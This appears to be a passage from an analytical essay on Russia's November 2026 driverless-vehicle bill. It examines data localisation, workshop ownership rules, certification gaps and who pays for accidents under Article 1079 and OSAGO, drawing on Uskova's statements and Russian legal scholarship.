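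The bill also makes security harder by requiring a link to a remote support service. The link is there to help a car in difficulty, but it also gives attackers a way in, and someone who breaks into the support service might reach a whole fleet rather than a single car. Uskova's old argument for keeping the intelligence in the cab is much weaker once the law requires an outside link.

РАПСИ reported that data on the vehicles' operation must be stored only in Russia, a rule close to Uskova's own views. In 2017 she called it "the right thing" to make foreign internet companies move their servers to Russia, because otherwise somebody abroad could switch off a service at any time. In October 2026 SecurityLab's *«Закон Яровой» для иномарок* reported a related proposal in the Duma to check what ordinary foreign cars send to their makers, from coordinates to microphone recordings.

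Local storage addresses the worry about surveillance better than Uskova's worry about the switch. A foreign maker that controls the software could still withhold an update, even if every recording stayed in Moscow. The rule may also make it harder for that maker to compare a fault in Russia with the same fault elsewhere.

Only authorised workshops could service the vehicles, except for tyre fitting and refuelling. This restriction has a good safety reason, since a mechanic who replaces a windscreen can leave a camera slightly misaligned. But an authorised workshop would also have to be a Russian company in which foreign participants hold no more than half, although ownership does not affect a mechanic's skill. In regions without such a workshop, the manufacturer or its representative could do the work.

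The manufacturer of a foreign-made vehicle also needs a representative in Russia, who must provide a bank guarantee and is liable for harm from defects alongside the manufacturer and the developer of the driving system. The guarantee is sensible because a person injured in Russia might otherwise have to pursue a company in another country. It also makes entering the Russian market more expensive, particularly for small foreign developers.

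Uskova had recommended stricter rules in 2017, when she said Russia should copy Chinese laws that require a foreign company to have a local partner with a majority stake and to give access to its code. In the same interview she complained that her company had not worked out how to protect its know-how from copying in China while complying with the law there. The Russian bill caps foreign ownership only for repairers, and press reports mention no duty to hand over code. The bill gives Russian companies an advantage by burdening their foreign competitors. The reports do not mention the preferences Uskova requested in 2020, which would have helped Russian developers directly.

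### Certification centres after the law

The bill leaves most details of certification to be decided later. Its definition of a highly automated vehicle includes safety requirements that the government is to set, and SecurityLab reported that every model must meet them. The explanatory note, quoted by Агентство «Москва», mentions conformity assessment only in a general list with licensing, accreditation and state inspection. The list does not specify who would test a driving system or what score it would need. The press reports do not explain when a software update would require a new approval, although Vesti.ru noted that manufacturers and remote operators would have duties concerning updates.

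The government has known about the gap since at least October 2025, when Andrei Nikitin, then transport minister, listed setting up certification centres among the tasks necessary before driverless vehicles could enter public roads, according to www1.ru (2025). In September 2026 he said that Russia could create the centres after the law was adopted, the radio station Говорит Москва (2026) reported. On the day the bill reached the Duma, Москва 24 (2026) wrote that the authorities intended to set common requirements for admission to the roads.

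Nikitin's sequence makes some sense, because a centre needs a legal standard to test against, but the timing is difficult. For cars to use the new rules from the start, the government would have to write the requirements, and the centres would then have to find staff, build their tests and examine the first models, all before September 2027. Under a strict reading of the definition, a car cannot qualify as a highly automated vehicle until those requirements exist. Officials could meet the date by accepting results from the experimental regimes, but most of those results come from cars with a test driver on board.

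## Who pays for an accident

Even a certified car will sometimes injure someone. Uskova's only known statement on who should then pay dates from 2016. In EWDN's article on the dangers of driverless cars, she said that artificial intelligence was so far just a system for preventing hazardous situations and hardly intervened in the driving. Once it became more capable, she said, Russia would need new legislation, "and the developing company will be responsible".

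Her company was a developer, so she was predicting a burden on her own business. That makes the remark more convincing than her requests for subsidies, although she risked little by making it while such cars were years away. She spoke very briefly and did not say whether a victim would claim from the developer directly, or whether the owner would pay first and then recover the money. By "responsible" she could have meant a fine or a prison sentence as well as compensation. She also did not make clear whether she thought the developer should be responsible or simply expected that it would be.

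A hearing organised by a State Duma commission that March still put all responsibility on the person in the driver's seat, even if artificial intelligence controlled the car. Bykov, the road police officer, said the law required a human to control the vehicle and answer for the consequences, but that in essence the manufacturer's software would be responsible for what the autopilot did. His remark may identify the cause of an accident, but software cannot pay damages, and he named nobody the victim could sue.

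### Her remarks on insurance and safety

Uskova told TASS in 2020 that insurance would have to change, but she did not say how or repeat her view that developers should pay. Compulsory motor insurance (OSAGO) covers the people who own and drive a car, so a developer that became liable would need a different kind of policy. She may have had this in mind, but the interview does not show it.

Uskova also defended the safety of unmanned farm machines in Realnoe Vremya's *The unmanned system is more predictable and safer*. Asked about a robot tractor going out of control in a farmyard, she replied that a drunk tractor driver was more likely to cause this, because her system worked offline and was very hard to break into. She said the unmanned system was "in this case" more predictable and safer than equipment run by a man. She gave no accident figures, and her claim concerned farm machines and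 a driver who had been drinking, so it is not a general claim about cars.

If driverless cars turned out to be safer, fewer people would need compensation, but their claims might be harder to settle. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is plainly at fault, but when software misreads a shadow, the fault may lie with the people who wrote it, the owner who failed to update it or the mechanic who fitted the camera.

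### Whom the car should sacrifice

The 2016 survey by Uskova's company dealt with a different problem. Respondents wanted a driverless car to save as many lives as possible, and Uskova said developers had to take such moral criteria into account. Her own engineers started from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, a science fiction rule that a robot may not harm a human being, and tried to minimise casualties. However, the rule does not help when every available move harms somebody.

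Uskova reasonably questions whether respondents had pictured themselves as the passenger, since a person can approve of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save others in a questionnaire and still refuse to buy one.

A survey of this kind cannot settle liability, however. Suppose a driverless car swerves to avoid three children and breaks a cyclist's leg. Most of the respondents would presumably approve, but somebody still has to pay for the cyclist's medical bills and lost wages, even if swerving was the best option. Most accidents probably involve no such choice, because the car fails to detect someone.

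The ethical question of whom a car should sacrifice could affect who is liable for an accident. Ayusheeva and Anisimov (2024), in *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Unmanned Vehicles*, argued that a software developer should be liable only if it could foresee the harm. A developer that programs a car to sacrifice its passenger has foreseen that harm, so under their test the programming could weaken its defence in court.

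### Liability without fault

Under Russian law, people who cause harm can normally avoid paying by proving that they were not at fault. Article 1079 of the Civil Code already removes that defence from anyone who holds a "source of increased danger", such as a car. The holder must compensate an injured pedestrian even after driving perfectly, unless the harm resulted from an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control or the pedestrian intended it. The holder need not be the legal owner, although press reports usually translate the word as "owner". For example, a taxi company that leases its cars is their holder.

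The rule fits driverless cars at least as well as ordinary ones. According to Ayusheeva and Anisimov, the courts treat an activity as a source of increased danger if people cannot fully control it and it is therefore more likely to cause harm. They saw no need to add driverless vehicles to the article, because its list of dangerous activities is open. Иванова came to the same view and wrote that legal scholars agree on it.

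The victim can be compensated without anyone having to find the faulty line of code, but the owner may have to pay for a defect that only the developer could have prevented. The article is less useful when two cars collide, because what their holders owe each other depends on fault. If one car was driving itself, a court would have to decide what fault means for a vehicle without a driver.

### From the 2018 experiment to the drafts of 2026

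The decree that began the 2018 road experiment made the vehicle's owner liable for accidents, according to Гирич (2024), in *Сравнение правового регулирования ответственности за вред, причиненный беспилотными транспортными средствами*. The 2020 safety concept was vaguer. It proposed considering the vehicle's properties, the state of the road infrastructure and the driver's part in the driving, but offered courts no rule for weighing these factors.

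The 2022 regime for driverless lorries on the M-11 motorway required owners to insure their liability for at least 10 million roubles under OSAGO. Neither Гирич nor Иванова describes a special liability rule in the other 2022 regime, which covered Yandex's cars. If that regime had no such rule, Article 1079 applied.

The transport ministry's first draft law, published in 2021, also made the owner liable by default. Under Article 10, the vehicle's holder, in practice the driver or the driver's employer, had to pay unless they could prove an extraordinary event or the victim's intent. The manufacturer was liable for design defects and for giving false or insufficient information.

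In February 2024 the ministry announced a version that made two more parties liable. The dispatcher had to watch the vehicle remotely and switch off the autopilot if necessary, and would be liable for accidents caused by failing to do so. The dealer would be liable for poor maintenance. Ivanova thought this arrangement in effect stayed within Article 1079, with the owner liable by default and the others liable only for particular causes.

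A drawback of the Russian rules, as Girich read them, was that someone injured by a defect had to claim from the manufacturer directly, so the victim had to know the cause first. The rules that the Chinese city of Shenzhen adopted in 2022 are much easier for victims. The driver pays the victim even if the car was defective. If there was no driver, the owner or operator pays. Whoever paid can then recover the money from the seller or manufacturer.

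In June 2026 the press gave two apparently conflicting accounts of the ministry's latest draft. On 5 June CNews (2026), citing Коммерсантъ, ran the headline *За аварии с беспилотными авто в России будут платить владельцы машин, а не разработчики* (owners, not developers, will pay for accidents involving driverless cars in Russia). Later that month Autonews (2026) reported in *Минтранс заявил, что разработчики беспилотников будут отвечать за ДТП* that developers would be liable, although it added that liability would depend on the circumstances.

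Both can be right if the owner pays the victim first and the developer repays the owner later. *Водителя нет, а виноват кто?* (Life.ru, 2026) described the draft this way on 6 November, a week before the bill reached the Duma. Insurers supported the idea. Sergei Demidov, a vice-president of the insurer Renaissance, wanted victims to receive an insurance payment as they do now and experts to look for the technical cause afterwards. If they found a defect, a software error, poor servicing or a mistake by the remote operator, the insurer could reclaim its money from whoever was responsible.

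### The November 2026 bill

According to РАПСИ, the bill requires whoever controlled the vehicle's movement at the time of an accident to pay for the harm, and takes the vehicle's level of automation into account. If that person does not have to pay, the owner does, because the car is a source of increased danger. The rule is simple enough to apply when a human is steering, whether from the driver's seat or from a remote support centre.

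The bill does not specify who controls a car that is driving itself. One reading is that nobody does, so the owner pays. DEITA.RU (2026) took this reading in *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о беспилотных автомобилях*, reporting that the owner would be liable if there was no driver or nobody could identify one. The developer could also be said to control the car, since its software chooses the speed and direction. That would bring the law close to Uskova's 2016 prediction. So could the remote support service, because its operators can take over. The first reading looks the most natural, since the owner's duty would otherwise have little left to cover, but the bill should specify this rather than leave courts to guess.

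The Transport Ministry told РИА Новости (2026), in *Минтранс рассказал, кто будет виноват в ДТП с беспилотным автомобилем*, that the bill determines the liability of the owner, the manufacturer, the developer and others. Investigators would consider which mode the car was in, whether the system was working properly and whether people had followed the operating rules. RB.RU (2026), in *Беспилотные автомобили оснастят защитой от хакеров и «чёрными ящиками»*, added service centres and remote operators to the list. These accounts explain who may end up paying, but are less clear about whom the victim should approach first.

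Developers would not escape in any case, since a foreign manufacturer's representative would share liability for defects with the manufacturer and the developer.

The bill also changes OSAGO. The price of an ordinary policy depends on past claims and on the driver's age and experience, which mean little when nobody is driving. РАПСИ reported that for highly automated vehicles, insurers would replace these factors with a coefficient, set by the Bank of Russia, that raises the premium. The owner of a driverless car would therefore pay a surcharge, at least at first, whereas Uskova's argument about safety supports a discount.

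Some caution is justified. Only 317 driverless vehicles were connected to the ERA-GLONASS emergency system when the bill reached the Duma, according to РИА Новости, and insurers cannot learn much about rare, serious accidents from so few. But if claims history never affects the price, a careful taxi company will pay the same as a careless one. The bank could reduce the coefficient as evidence accumulates, though that would reward the whole industry rather than the companies with the fewest accidents.

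An insurer could also reclaim its payment from an owner who had not installed a mandatory software update, if the missing update caused the accident or increased the payout. This gives owners a strong reason to install updates, but it is harder on them if an update is faulty, because they cannot inspect it or safely refuse it.

Until the Duma passes the planned amendments on administrative and criminal penalties, it will be unclear who receives the fine when an empty car runs a red light, or who might go to prison if it kills someone. According to Иванова, a driver in France is not criminally liable while the automated system is driving, but becomes liable after taking control, ignoring a request to take over or disregarding police instructions.

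### A pedestrian and a driverless taxi

Suppose a level 4 taxi with nobody on board hits a pedestrian, whose treatment and lost earnings come to 2 million roubles. OSAGO's limit for injury to one person became 500,000 roubles in 2015. This example assumes that the limit was still the same in December 2026, which searches did not confirm, and that the injury is serious enough for the full payment. That leaves 1.5 million roubles for somebody else to pay. The table assumes that the owner is liable whenever the car drives itself, and that insurers can recover money in the way they have requested.

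| Cause | Who pays the pedestrian | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Insurer 500,000; taxi company 1.5 million | Developer or manufacturer, 2 million, if someone proves the fault |
| Skipped mandatory update | Insurer 500,000; taxi company 1.5 million | Taxi company, 2 million |
| Remote operator steers into the pedestrian | Insurer 500,000; operator's employer 1.5 million | Operator's employer, 2 million |

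If a software fault causes an accident, who pays depends on whether the fault can be proved. The event recorder may show that the taxi did not brake, but not whether the cause was the neural network, a dirty camera or an outdated map. If the experts cannot agree on the cause, the taxi company and its insurer have to pay.

Suppose the skipped update did not cause the accident but made the taxi brake later, raising the harm from 800,000 roubles to 2 million. The insurer pays 500,000 either way, so it may have nothing to reclaim. If the harm would otherwise have been 300,000 roubles, the skipped update has raised the payout by 200,000. Press reports do not explain whether the insurer could then reclaim the extra 200,000 or the full 500,000.

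The remote operator had taken control, so the bill's main rule applies. But an operator can also cause harm by doing nothing, for instance by missing an alert while watching another car, and would then arguably never have controlled the taxi's movement. The 2024 draft covered this by making the dispatcher liable for failing to monitor the vehicle. Under the bill, the pedestrian might have to claim from the taxi company, which would then have to claim from the support service.

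A higher limit would help the pedestrian in all three cases. With the 10 million roubles of cover that lorries on the M-11 needed in 2022, the insurer would pay the whole 2 million, even if the taxi company could not afford its share. Ayusheeva and Anisimov wrote that Germany similarly allows compensation for death and injury of up to 10 million euros for an automated car, compared with 5 million for an ordinary one.

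### How many companies should be liable

Иванова, whose article appeared some months before the bill, wanted the law to name more parties. She argued that the software's developer and supplier should be liable because their product controls how the car recognises obstacles, plans its route and follows the traffic rules. In her view, the owner or manufacturer alone should not bear the consequences of the developer's and supplier's errors.

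She made the same case for suppliers of infrastructure, such as communications, navigation and road markings. A roadside sensor that sends a false signal can make a working car brake or swerve. The supplier would be liable only if its failure to do its job had caused the harm. In 2016 Uskova wanted special lanes for driverless cars, with their own signs and markings. These would have made supplier liability more important, because the more a car relies on such equipment, the more accidents its suppliers can cause.

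Иванова would apply this wider scheme only at levels 4 and 5. She thought infrastructure suppliers could be left out again at level 5, because a fully autonomous car should not need them. But the bill allows even a level 5 car to drive itself only while connected to remote support, so a telecoms failure could still contribute to an accident.

Ayusheeva and Anisimov went further in one respect by proposing that, at levels 4 and 5, the operator or software developer should be liable without fault instead of the owner. But they also require the harm to be foreseeable, which greatly weakens the proposal. Developers of neural networks often cannot predict a particular mistake, so this test could excuse them in exactly the accidents for which victims most need a simple rule, and the owner would then have to pay.

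Making more parties liable also leads to more disputes about what caused an accident. Иванова acknowledged that her scheme would require compulsory accident analysis, regular safety audits and road systems that detect faults, all of which would delay driverless vehicles. She therefore suggested two simpler alternatives. Under the first, joint liability, a victim could demand the full sum from any company involved, and the companies would then divide it among themselves. Under the second, all the companies could pay into a compensation fund.

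Joint liability is good for victims but risky for a small developer, which might have to pay 2 million roubles for an accident that was mostly somebody else's fault. A fund spreads the cost, but it weakens the incentive to be careful unless companies with more accidents pay more.

Иванова also accepted that the law might deliberately exempt some parties from liability to encourage technical progress. This is the strongest objection to wide liability, which might deter companies like Uskova's. Her company supplied driving systems for other people's vehicles, so it would rarely have been the first to pay under the 2021 draft, but under Иванова's scheme it would be a possible defendant after every serious accident.

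Exempting developers shifts the cost to taxi companies, which will then pay less for the software or demand a guarantee from its developer. It also removes pressure on the company best placed to correct the error. Protecting the owner too much has a similar effect. Too little protection can lead to excessive control. Иванова cites a warning that manufacturers and dealers might remotely disable the autopilot, or even the whole car, if an owner missed a service.

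Uncertainty may deter developers more than liability does. A company that knows it must pay for proven software faults can estimate the cost, buy insurance and add both to its price. It cannot do this if a court might decide years later that it was "controlling" every car it had sold. Compulsory insurance for developers would help make the cost predictable. Ayusheeva and Anisimov proposed it for everyone involved in such transport systems, but press reports on the bill mention compulsory cover only for owners.
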